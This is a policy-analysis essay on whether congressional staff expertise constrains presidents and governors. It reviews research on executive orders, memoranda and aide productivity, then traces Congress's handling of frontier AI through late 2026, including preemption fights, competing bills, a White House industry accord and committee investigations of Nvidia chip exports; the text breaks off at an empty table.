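Hiring specialists to read AI companies' reports is worthwhile only if expertise changes what a legislature does. People who think Congress has lost its expertise expect that it would, while people who blame incentives expect members to ignore the specialists or give them other work. Researchers have tested parts of this disagreement, mostly by counting presidents' orders and members' bills, which are well recorded and much easier to count than oversight.

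### Executive orders before and after 1945

Courts generally treat a president's executive orders to agencies as binding unless the orders clearly conflict with a statute or the Constitution. Several studies of the period since the Second World War have found that presidents issue fewer of these orders under divided government, even though they have more reason to issue them when a hostile Congress will not pass their bills.

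Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, argue that the effect of divided government on executive orders depends on legislative capacity. A president can issue orders only within the limits of existing law. A Congress with few staff can't write tight laws, even for a president it distrusts, so a president from the other party has both a motive to act alone and plenty of room to do it. A well-staffed Congress can leave an opposing president little room and give an ally more. Divided government should therefore lead to more orders when capacity is low and fewer when it is high.

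To test this, they counted the orders presidents issued each year from 1905 to 2013, leaving out ceremonial ones. The yearly total ranged from 20 to 501. From 1905 to 1944, presidents issued 55 percent more orders a year under divided government than under unified government. From 1945 to 2013, they issued 10 percent fewer.

These percentages come from a regression on a logarithmic scale. The coefficient for divided government is 0.44 in the early period, and e^0.44 is about 1.55, or 55 percent more. In the later period it is −0.11, and e^−0.11 is about 0.90, or 10 percent fewer. The regression compares each president only with himself, so a president who tended to issue many executive orders does not distort the result. It also adjusts for war, inflation, federal spending, a long-run trend, and the start and end of administrations.

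Both results are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that if divided government made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in twenty. The probability is well below that threshold for the early period but only barely below it for the later one. If the later period starts in 1946 instead of 1945, chance would produce such a gap about 11 times in 100. The difference between the two periods is more secure, since chance would produce one that large only about 1 time in 100.

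But the early result depends on just six of the forty years, the ones with divided government: 1911–1912, 1919–1920 and 1931–1932. These were the last two years of the Taft, Wilson and Hoover presidencies. The regression compares each president with himself, so the whole 55 percent comes from how these three presidents' final years differed from their earlier ones. Wilson's final years followed a world war, and Hoover's fell during the Depression. Only seven presidents served in the early period, and margins of error calculated from so few are often too narrow.

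Bolton and Thrower have a partial answer. Instead of divided government, they used two measures that vary more, and found that presidents in the early period issued more orders when they were ideologically further from Congress and when their party held fewer seats. They also removed whole classes of orders. In 1930, for instance, Congress set a retirement age for federal employees that presidents could waive by executive order, and these waivers could have inflated Hoover's total. Removing them barely changed the result.

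### Whether capacity explains the change

Bolton and Thrower chose the mid-1940s because Congress was then building up its own sources of information. In 1914, House and Senate committees had just over 300 staff in total, and Congress often borrowed experts from the agencies it was supposed to check. In 1946, the Legislative Reorganization Act gave committees professional staff, and Congress also passed the Administrative Procedure Act.

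Some of these changes came much earlier, though. GAO dates from 1921, and the government has had to publish executive orders since 1935. Publication also gives Congress information but not expertise, so a comparison of the two periods can't show how much of the difference came from hiring people.

A second test dropped the split at 1945 and measured capacity directly, by legislative spending and then by the number of committee staff. Spending covers things like the Botanic Garden, so staff numbers are the better measure of expertise. With either measure, divided government went with more orders when capacity was low and fewer when it was high. In the version that uses staff, the coefficient for divided government is 1.68 − 0.24 × ln(committee staff). Applying this formula to staff numbers from different periods gives rough estimates:

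| Committee staff, both chambers | Orders under divided government, compared with unified |
|---|---|
| 300 (about the 1914 level) | 36% more |
| 1,100 | No difference |
| 2,372 (2022) | 17% fewer |
| 3,041 (1994) | 22% fewer |

The loss of 669 committee staff between 1994 and 2022 changes the estimate by only about five percentage points. Adding 100 people to the 2022 total would reduce orders under divided government by about 1 percent, or half an order in a year with 50. The formula also counts every committee employee equally, so it can't show the effect of adding 100 AI specialists.

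The staff data are also thin. For the years before 1947, counts exist only for 1914, 1930 and 1935, and Bolton and Thrower estimated the other years from the nearest counts.

Congress's capacity grew mainly after the war, when much else was changing, including the size of the president's own staff. Bolton and Thrower tested whether the growth in the president's staff explained the change, using spending on the president's office, and found that this spending did not significantly change the effect of divided government. Committee staff still mattered when they included both measures together, but legislative spending just missed significance in the same test. All these measures rose together, so their effects are hard to separate. The size and unity of the majority party did not explain the change either, but other causes remain possible. For instance, television news may have made defying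 Congress more damaging for a president.

If staff losses free presidents to act alone, the early pattern should have started to return after the staff cuts of 1995. But from 1995 to 2013, presidents still issued fewer executive orders under divided government. This does not refute the theory, because the formula predicts only a small change from cuts of that size, but it suggests that the cuts had little effect on how presidents used executive orders.

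LegBranch's *Congressional Capacity and Presidential Unilateralism* uses the study to suggest that people who worry about presidents legislating by executive order should pay more attention to staff numbers and turnover. That may be good advice, but the study only weakly supports it. The study mainly compares a Congress with hardly any experts to one with thousands of staff, while today's choice is between somewhat more staff and somewhat fewer.

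The theory also gives little reason to expect experts to restrain a president whose party controls Congress, because a capable Congress gives an allied president more discretion. It therefore would not have predicted much resistance to President Trump's spending freezes and tariffs in 2025. Bolton and Thrower write that checking a president takes a legislature with "not only the will but also the ability to do so". On this point, their view is closer than it might seem to that of scholars who emphasize incentives.

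### Memoranda and other directives

Presidents can also give instructions through memoranda, which can have the same legal force as executive orders. Executive orders and proclamations must appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but memoranda need not. In 2012, for example, the Obama administration used a memorandum from the Department of Homeland Security to protect from deportation many immigrants who had arrived as children. If a president switches from orders to memoranda to avoid attention, a count of executive orders will make the president seem more restrained than they are.

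Kaufman and Rogowski, in *Divided Government, Strategic Substitution, and Presidential Unilateralism*, examined 33,921 directives of all kinds from 1946 to 2020. Many were trivial, so they trained a statistical model to estimate each directive's importance from its wording. They trained it on executive orders that other researchers had rated using sources such as newspapers and law reviews. They then studied the top 18 percent, about 80 directives a year.

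Presidents issued 68 percent of these important directives as executive orders or proclamations under unified government and 58 percent under divided government. The gap shrank to between 4 and 7 percentage points after adjusting for differences between presidents and, in most versions of the analysis, for policy area and the stage of the president's term. There was no clear difference among unimportant directives, where presidents have less reason to avoid attention.

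Kaufman and Rogowski then used Bolton and Thrower's set of control variables to predict the number of important directives each year:

| Type of important directive | Difference under divided government | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive orders | 5% fewer | No |
| Proclamations | 17% more | No |
| Memoranda and other types | 48% more | Yes |
| All types together | 25% more | Yes |

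Presidents who face an opposing Congress may issue slightly fewer executive orders, but they seem to act alone more often overall, and this result holds up under many combinations of control variables. That is a serious problem for the claim that Congress has restrained such presidents since 1945. The result doesn't show what would happen if Congress had more staff, because Kaufman and Rogowski did not measure capacity. Their data also start in 1946, so they can't compare the postwar Congress with the weaker one before it. Presidents might have acted alone even more often if Congress had stayed as weak as it was in 1914.

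If presidents choose memoranda to avoid attention, they must expect Congress to act on the directives it notices. More staff could help Congress notice more of them, and finding a memorandum takes less expertise than judging a technical claim. This applies to AI, where presidents have used both executive orders and memoranda. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023 and a national security memorandum a year later. The memorandum was public but had a classified annex.

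In the Niskanen Center's 2023 podcast episode *Do presidents have the power to act alone?*, Rogowski says presidents had issued directives over the previous five years at the highest rate in American history. Another guest, the political scientist Dino Christenson, is less worried. He argues that significant unilateral actions are still scarce because presidents fear how the public will react if Congress or the courts object. If he is right, Congress can restrain a president partly by objecting publicly, without passing a law. But it would still need to know what the president had done and be able to explain why it mattered.

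### What governors do

American states offer many more cases to study than Congress, which is a single legislature whose formal powers seldom change. In *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems*, Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019) collected 24,609 orders that governors issued between 1993 and 2013, and kept the 15,762 that dealt with policy.

They found that the number of orders governors issued under divided government depended on the legislature's powers. Where legislatures could not review agencies' rules, governors issued about 4.8 more orders a year under divided government than under unified government. Where legislatures could suspend rules, governors issued about three fewer. Governors also issued about four fewer orders a year when their opponents had enough votes to override a veto. A president's opponents in Congress rarely have those votes,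 and Congress lost its legislative veto in *Chadha*.

Neither the number of legislative staff nor legislators' pay, by contrast, had a clear relationship with the number of orders. This isn't a direct test of Bolton and Thrower's theory that expertise matters. The theory predicts fewer orders only under divided government, while Barber and colleagues checked whether governors issued fewer orders overall where legislatures had more staff.

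The timing of executive orders also suggests that formal powers matter. Thrower and Bolton report in *Legislative Constraints, Ideological Conflict, and the Timing of Executive Unilateralism* that governors under divided government issue more orders between legislative sessions, but only in states where the legislature has no control over special sessions. Even a legislature with many analysts can't pass a law in response to an order if it can't meet.

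In *Checks in the Balance*, Bolton and Thrower define capacity as a legislature's resources combined with its policymaking powers. Drawing on the history of Congress and thousands of governors' orders, they argue that a legislature needs both to stop executives from bypassing it. This seems more convincing than an argument about staff alone. The evidence from the states is clearer for powers than for resources, but states did not adopt those powers at random, so the states that have them may also differ in other ways.

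### What staff add to lawmaking

There is better evidence that staff affect how much members legislate. Aides usually write the bills, but only the members' names appear on them, so it is hard to tell whether a productive office has good aides or a good member. *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji 2025) separates the two by following aides who moved between offices. It uses House payroll records from 2016 to 2022, which cover roughly 15,000 staff in members' personal offices, about 2,800 of whom moved.

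Economists call this a mover design. Suppose one office produces 20 bills a quarter and another produces 10. An aide moves from the first office to the second, and the second office's output rises by two bills while the first's falls by two. This suggests the aide contributes about two bills a quarter. With thousands of moves, researchers can estimate what each aide contributes and what each office would produce without its aides. If the aides' contributions add up to nine bills in the first office and five in the second, staff account for four bills of the ten-bill gap between the offices, or 40 percent.

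Kao and Ji compared offices above and below the median in this way, and concluded that staff account for at least 40 percent of the gap in bills written. Their main estimates for each stage of a bill's life were:

| Difference between high- and low-output offices | Share due to staff |
|---|---|
| Bills introduced | 49% |
| Bills that leave committee or pass the House | 20–25% |
| Bills that become law | About 40% |
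| Score that gives important bills more weight | About 40% |

The share probably drops in the middle stages because committee staff take over the text and party leaders decide which bills get a vote. Kao and Ji suggest that personal staff matter more again in the later stages because getting a bill through the Senate and signed takes more work and connections.

The method could mislead if aides tended to join offices that were about to become busier anyway, for example because the member had just become a committee chair. Kao and Ji checked for this by estimating each aide's contribution from odd-numbered quarters and testing it on even-numbered ones. Output began to change soon after an aide arrived, not before, and stayed different until the aide left.

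The estimates could still understate or overstate what staff know. If an aide stays with one member throughout, the method attributes that aide's work to the member, which makes staff look less important. But it also attributes to aides anything that follows them from job to job, including their contacts, so an aide whose lobbyist friends supply finished bills looks as productive as one who writes them.

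The 40 percent figure also doesn't show what would happen if every office hired more people. Committees and the full House have limited time, so better staff might help one member's bill get ahead of another's without increasing the number of laws. The effect of hiring more staff across Congress could be much smaller than the gap between offices suggests.

Kao and Ji also found that effective aides accomplish more when they work for effective members. An AI specialist would probably achieve much less in the office of a member with no interest in legislating. This fits the incentive view and suggests that spreading specialists evenly across Congress would waste some of their skill.

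### The caucuses that lost their staff in 1995

Payroll records show the effects of aides moving, but not of Congress taking staff away. Those effects are hard to study because budget cuts usually hit every office at once, leaving no unaffected offices for comparison. An exception came in 1995, when House Republicans abolished legislative service organizations. These were officially certified caucuses, or groups of members with a shared interest, that could use House resources to pay for offices and full-time staff. The Democratic Study Group, for example, gave Democrats research on bills.

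In LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker*, the political scientist Andrew Clarke treats the change as a natural experiment. He matched members who had led these organizations with similar members of the same party who had not, and compared how effective each group was at lawmaking before and after 1995. The leaders who lost their staff became less effective by several measures, even after he allowed for differences such as positions of influence.

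Leaders of the Democratic Study Group had been considerably better than other Democrats at getting bills out of committee, but much of that advantage disappeared once the group lost its House resources, including staff. The group disbanded soon afterwards. Other groups, including the Congressional Black Caucus and the Republican Study Committee, found ways to adapt.

Comparing members of the same party helps account for the Democrats' loss of their majority in 1995, since it affected all of them. However, leaders of successful caucuses may have had more influence to lose than other Democrats. They lost offices and an organization as well as researchers, so the fall in effectiveness doesn't measure the value of expertise alone. Clarke acknowledges that the example is dated and that many other things in Congress changed at the same time.

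Committee staff are more closely involved in oversight than caucus staff or personal aides. In a chapter of *Congress Overwhelmed*, Casey Burgat and Charles Hunt describe how committee staff "clear the runway" for legislation. Kao and Ji cite one study that found committees with experienced staff produce more legislation, and another that found experienced staff can help committee chairs and new members, but not the average member. These findings are correlations, so they may partly reflect good staff preferring to work for committees that are already busy.

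### How to test oversight itself

None of these studies measures how good Congress is at oversight. A committee can produce many bills and still believe an agency's false account of a program. A president may issue fewer executive orders because Congress has written tighter laws, or because he now gives the same instructions in memoranda. The closest evidence is probably the drop in outside researchers at hearings after the Office of Technology Assessment closed, but that shows whom committees listened to, not whether they caught mistakes.

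None of the studies concerns AI, and the effect of staff on AI oversight could be larger or smaller than in the areas studied. One specialist might make a big difference in an office that has none. But if a company keeps its test results secret, the specialist may have little to examine.

A lottery would give a clearer answer. Congress could randomly assign AI specialists to some of the House subcommittees that wanted one. Random assignment would make the subcommittees that got a specialist similar, on average, to those that didn't, including in how much their members cared about oversight. The study would need to measure separately whether staff found a problem and whether members acted on it.

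GAO could help with the first measurement because it regularly finds mistakes in agencies' accounts of their programs before it publishes an audit. Researchers could give both groups of subcommittees the same agency documents, including reports on AI testing, and see whose staff found the mistakes GAO had found. The graders would not know which subcommittees had specialists. For the second measurement, researchers would record whether members asked for more information, whether the agency supplied it, and whether the agency corrected the mistake.

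Such a study would have to be fairly large. Even if all of the House's roughly 100 subcommittees took part, with 50 in each group, the study could reliably detect only a big improvement, such as a rise from 30 to 58 percent in the share that found a particular mistake. Giving each subcommittee several sets of documents would make the results more precise. Staff might share what they learned with colleagues on other subcommittees, which would make the specialists look less useful than they were.

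The study should also cover periods of both unified and divided government. If subcommittees with specialists found more mistakes but pursued them only when the other party held the presidency, Congress would need better incentives as well as more expertise. If they also got more mistakes corrected under a president of their own party, that would be strong evidence that a lack of expertise had been limiting oversight.

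## What Congress has done about frontier AI since 2023

Congress began studying frontier AI in earnest in 2023 but had not passed a law to govern it by December 2026. All four views can explain that outcome, so the details of what Congress did are more useful for comparing them. If ignorance was the main obstacle, members should have done more as they learned more. If incentives were the main obstacle, members' conduct should have followed elections and the president's wishes, whatever they knew. If AI moved too fast for Congress, bills that members were ready to pass should have become outdated before they could pass them. If delegation works, Congress should have done best on chip exports, where a statute already gives an agency authority.

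### The Senate forums and the House task force

In September 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues from both parties began holding nine closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums. More than 150 executives, researchers, union leaders and advocates took part. At the first meeting, which included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, senators had to submit their questions in writing. In May 2024 the four organizers published a roadmap that called for $32 billion a year for civilian AI research. The roadmap left rules for frontier models to the committees.

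The House set up a task force of 24 members, half from each party. Two unusually well-qualified members led it: Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a degree in computer science. In December 2024, the task force published a report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. It advised Congress to legislate step by step and let existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields.

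Congress did little with what it had learned, which suggests that ignorance was not the main obstacle. For example, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar got a bill on AI accountability through a Senate committee in 2024, and in January 2025 Thune became majority leader, with more control over the Senate's agenda than anyone else. Yet in September 2026 he was still working on a successor bill and did not know whether it would get "any traction", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

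People who worry about lost expertise can answer that briefings can't replace staff. The forums and the task force were temporary and left no permanent office behind. Congressional staff also leave quickly, so many of the aides who organized the forums have probably gone. But a lack of expertise better explains why Congress might write a poor law than why leaders who had a bill did not bring it to a vote.

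### The attempt to bar state AI laws

The longest-running dispute is about preemption, which means federal law displacing state law on the same subject. States had begun to pass their own AI laws, and technology companies wanted one national standard. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into a huge budget bill, which the House passed by one vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no if she had.

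In the Senate, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz tried to save the ban by tying it to federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. Even Cruz voted for removal once his deal had collapsed, so the margin overstates opposition to the ban.

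Greene's mistake shows that members can miss something important in a long bill, though she would have needed more reading time rather than technical training to catch it. The Senate responded quickly, removing the ban 40 days after the House had passed it, because governors and other state officials had noticed the clause and complained to their senators. This was fire-alarm oversight much as McCubbins and Schwartz described it, except that the complaints were about Congress's own bill.

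Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws in December 2025, through the annual defense bill, and failed. President Trump then signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, but lawsuits and lost funding can discourage states from passing AI laws.

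The dispute has lasted because each side has something the other wants. Cruz says a federal standard must deal with a "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposes preempting state laws with a weak federal standard and wants independent testing. A bill that combined preemption with strong federal rules could in principle satisfy both, but members would have to agree on how strong the rules should be. More experts could help draft such a compromise, but the parties themselves would have to decide how much each should give up.

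Congress has passed a law on a different kind of AI harm. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. The House approved it 409–2, and it became law about eleven months after Cruz and Klobuchar first introduced it. Victims had come forward, members needed no special knowledge to understand the harm, and both parties and the president could support the bill. Congress can therefore act quickly enough on at least some AI harms. Dangers from frontier models differ because they mostly have no victims yet.

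### Executive orders on AI

While Congress debated, presidents made several changes to AI policy that it did not vote on. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. He later ordered agencies to remove obstacles to AI development, speed up permits for data centers and avoid buying models that the administration considers ideologically biased. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

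Biden's order took effect quickly because it relied on old, broad delegations and did not need a new law. But another president could cancel it with a signature. Delegating to an agency carries this risk when the agency's goal changes with the president.

### The Great American AI Act and its rivals

The most comprehensive federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, the draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that cover whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". It would also preempt state laws on AI development for three years. House Republicans wanted a much longer preemption of ten years in 2025, but AI time horizons would still double ten times during the three years at the rate METR currently measures.

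Other members have proposed different designs, some of which Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes:

| Sponsors | Main requirement | Department in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan | Public safety frameworks from large developers; three-year preemption of state laws on AI development | Commerce |
| Warner and Schatz | Government access to new models at least 45 days before release; safety plans; incident reports within 30 days, or 72 hours for imminent threats to national security | A new AI Safety Board in Commerce |
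| Hawley and Blumenthal | A program to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control | Energy |
| Lieu and Moran | A "kill switch" for powerful models, and government power to order a shutdown | Homeland Security |

Members of Congress evidently have ideas for regulating frontier AI, and some of the duties they have proposed, such as the 72-hour deadline, would still make sense as the technology changes. But few congressional offices have the knowledge to decide which models count as frontier models or whether a kill switch would work.

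None of the bills had enough support to advance by mid-September 2026. Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax". Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-police" and worried that America would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Several senators said Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week. Some Republicans disagreed with their leaders. Josh Hawley wanted mandatory testing, and Tillis rejected the word "hoax", although he thought industry should take the first step.

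What happened to these bills mostly supports the incentive view. Their sponsors were ready to proceed, so technical change had not yet made the texts outdated, and party leaders gave political and economic reasons for holding back. But Johnson may be sincerely concerned about China. If so, he was acting on a policy he believes in, as Stonecash argues Republicans often do when they side with Trump.

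### Chip controls in the defense bill

The defense authorization bill passes every year, so members attach provisions to it that might never get a vote alone. In October 2025 the Senate's version included a rule requiring chipmakers to offer their most advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier AI, lobbied against the rule, and negotiators dropped it in December. That month Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to China.

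The idea returned in the bill for fiscal 2027. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that a proposed Senate amendment would ban exports of certain very powerful chips to countries of concern. It would also require security mechanisms that could reveal whether someone had diverted a chip to those countries. Congress had not passed either measure by December 4.

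Members of Congress understand chip exports better than most AI issues. They have held hearings on the subject for years, and the Commerce Department has specialists and clear legal authority. Congress still gave way to the president in 2025. A lack of expertise doesn't easily explain this. The outcome shows that when the president controls an agency, delegating to it can leave Congress with a policy many of its members oppose.

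### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Congress deferred most openly on September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch that day.

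Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

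The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The promises are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

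Each company therefore chooses its own auditor, and its own board reviews the result. Companies also choose their own financial auditors, but after the Enron and WorldCom scandals Congress created a board in 2002 to set standards for those auditors and inspect their work. No equivalent board oversees AI auditors. If a company asked for a narrow audit, the auditor could honestly approve its safety controls after testing very little.

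A task force of administration officials, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is responsible for the government's side of the Accord. Two weeks before the signing, Trahan argued for putting AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, rather than "buried inside the national security apparatus". Clayton's role suggests the administration is moving toward the arrangement she opposed.

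The December commitments give Congress no role. They do not require anyone to send it the audits, seek its approval of the auditors or tell it about missed deadlines. Congress could still ask for all of this. A committee could subpoena an audit report from a company and question Clayton about the task force at a hearing. The committee would then need someone who could tell whether the auditor had run the right tests.

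On the day of the signing, Mark Warner offered Congress an alternative. He asked the Senate to pass his AI Safety Board bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that Congress should not legislate hastily, and that he was working with Thune and Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks. Warner's bill did not have a number yet, so he probably expected to lose, and the failed attempt is weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for it. Outside the White House, Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not promise legislation.

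The Accord supports the incentive view more than any other, because Congress had bills available and its Republican leaders preferred to leave the matter to their president. It also gives some support to the view that legislatures are too slow. The White House went from a signing ceremony to dated promises in about nine weeks, while neither chamber of Congress had passed a frontier AI bill in three years. But getting voluntary promises from six willing companies is much easier than passing a law that would bind unwilling ones. The Accord is not a success for delegation either, because Congress did not authorize it or set any conditions.

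### The Nvidia investigation

Within two months of the signing, five congressional committees, all with Republican chairs, were looking into Nvidia over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips and may have diverted some to China. Commerce Department investigators opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but had announced no charges by early December.

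The case became a scandal in November 2026, when news organizations reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang resigned on November 12 but soon returned. He told the House committees that he had not believed she was a spy and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Nvidia says it complied with export law. According to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026), the Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, not as the subject of the investigation.

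| Committee | What it did by December 4 |
|---|---|
| House Select Committee on China | Questioned Huang under oath with Foreign Affairs on December 1; released the transcript |
| House Foreign Affairs | Also questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter; published information on chip export licenses |
| House Intelligence | Joined the letters that asked Huang and Teter to appear |
| House Energy and Commerce | Asked Nvidia and the Commerce Department for briefings |
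| Senate Banking | Questioned Huang in public on December 3; authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |

The committees moved quickly. Huang testified 27 days after the three House chairmen first wrote to him on November 4. John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, had said he would subpoena Huang if they could not agree on a date. Brett Guthrie requested briefings on November 18, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce*. The House's long pursuit of Donald McGahn shows how much slower an investigation can be when a president orders a witness not to testify.

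#### What the committees obtained

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) explains that Mast used the Export Control Reform Act to publish information about Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China. Companies normally expect the government to keep such applications confidential. Mast could do this because Congress had reserved that power when it delegated export controls to Commerce. The Accord gives no committee chairman a comparable power over the companies' audits.

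At the Senate hearing, Huang admitted that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips in them, Mollman and Feldman report in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). In 2025, when he was not under oath, he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He explained that smuggling is hard to stop because Nvidia often does not know who ends up using its chips. The company sells to computer makers, whose machines go to data centers, which may rent them to somebody else.

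Questioning Huang and Teter on consecutive days also helped. Huang repeatedly said Teter was responsible for export compliance and for checking customers. The next day, Teter said he believed Huang had withheld information from him, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Asked whether Huang had wanted him to contact the government about Megaspeed as a favor to the executive, Teter said one "must consider the possibility".

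Senator Andy Kim made the most important claim for oversight of the executive. According to *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026), Kim said Teter had testified that the Commerce Department gave him direct access to shape export rules before it issued them, and that Teter had shared drafts with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. If Kim's account is accurate, Nvidia could influence a rule before it was issued while the public had no chance to comment, because the law exempts export controls from the usual comment process.

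#### What the committees did not get

In the 253-page transcript of Jensen Huang's interview, the committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", or slightly more than one a page, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists some of the questions he could not answer, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them, and what checks it had done on the company. Nvidia's files should answer most of these questions, so the committees now need documents more than another interview with Huang.

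At the Senate hearing, Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott told Nvidia to preserve its records (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). House Democrats had already asked Lutnick to provide his department's communications with the company by December 1 (EconoTimes, *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe*, 2026). As the minority party, they could not issue a subpoena.

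Congress has had more trouble questioning the administration than the company. Scott first asked Lutnick to testify on December 10. Lutnick agreed to appear in public on December 17 only after repeated negotiations, the threat of a subpoena and White House involvement. Scott can now subpoena him without another vote if he fails to appear. A highly classified memo about Huang's relationship reportedly reached Lutnick and other senior officials, but the administration has not released it. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries asked in November for a classified briefing for members.

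The early December sessions ended with sworn testimony and a possible subpoena, but no finding that Nvidia or Huang had broken the law. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence that either had. The two House chairmen want Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The Commerce Department had already tightened controls on chips and on remote access to foreign data centers on November 16, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The industry had long expected that rule, so the investigation may have had little to do with it.

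#### Why Republicans investigated this time

Senate Republicans prepared to compel a member of Trump's cabinet to testify, and nobody audibly opposed the motion. On a simple version of the incentive view, they should have protected the administration, because Trump openly supported Huang. Trump called Huang twice during his brief absence from Nvidia, and Vance offered to have officials reassure the company's board.

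The members' incentives were unusual, though. Republicans and Democrats both want to look tough on China, and a story about a suspected spy gets far more attention than an audit of safety controls. The first letter went out the day after Republicans lost Congress in the election, when they had less to gain from defending Trump. Tillis, who pushed for the subpoena, is retiring and so won't face another primary. Most of the questions were for a company, so members could be severe without attacking the president directly.

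This explanation can fit almost anything, so someone who uses incentives to account for both the Accord and the Nvidia investigation needs to say in advance which of the two will be repeated.

Delegation worked well in one respect, because the export law gave Commerce something to enforce and Congress a way to publish its findings. It did badly at alerting Congress to problems. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, but most of the committees acted only after newspapers reported a scandal two years later. Moolenaar's committee asked Nvidia about its Asian sales in 2025, but Huang did not testify under oath until the scandal broke.

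Congress needed little technical expertise to ask who knew what, but it could need a great deal to judge the remedy. Huang told senators that Nvidia had developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips, and the defense bill might require security mechanisms for the same purpose. Somebody will have to judge whether such mechanisms work and how easily a smuggler could disable them. If Congress relies on Nvidia for that judgment, it will repeat the mistake it made with Boeing's border fence.

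### The 2026 election and the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, as Mollman notes in *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony* (2026). When the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, government will again be divided, and Democrats will control every committee's agenda and subpoenas. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so the sponsors of the AI proposals will have to reintroduce them.

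Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has promised to fight in the new Congress for "aggressive action" to rein in AI development. Jeffries has pointed to Trahan's work as evidence that his party is acting on AI, but some Democrats dislike her bill's preemption clause. House members have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus can organize briefings and build support for a bill, but it cannot issue subpoenas or amend legislation, and it has no House-funded staff of its own.

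Committees will have new leaders when Democrats take over in January, but Congress will employ roughly the same number of AI specialists as in December. If investigations of the administration's AI policy suddenly multiply, a gain in expertise cannot be the reason. An early test comes four weeks after the takeover, when the Accord's second set of deadlines falls due.

| View | Conduct in 2027 that would count against it |
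|---|---|
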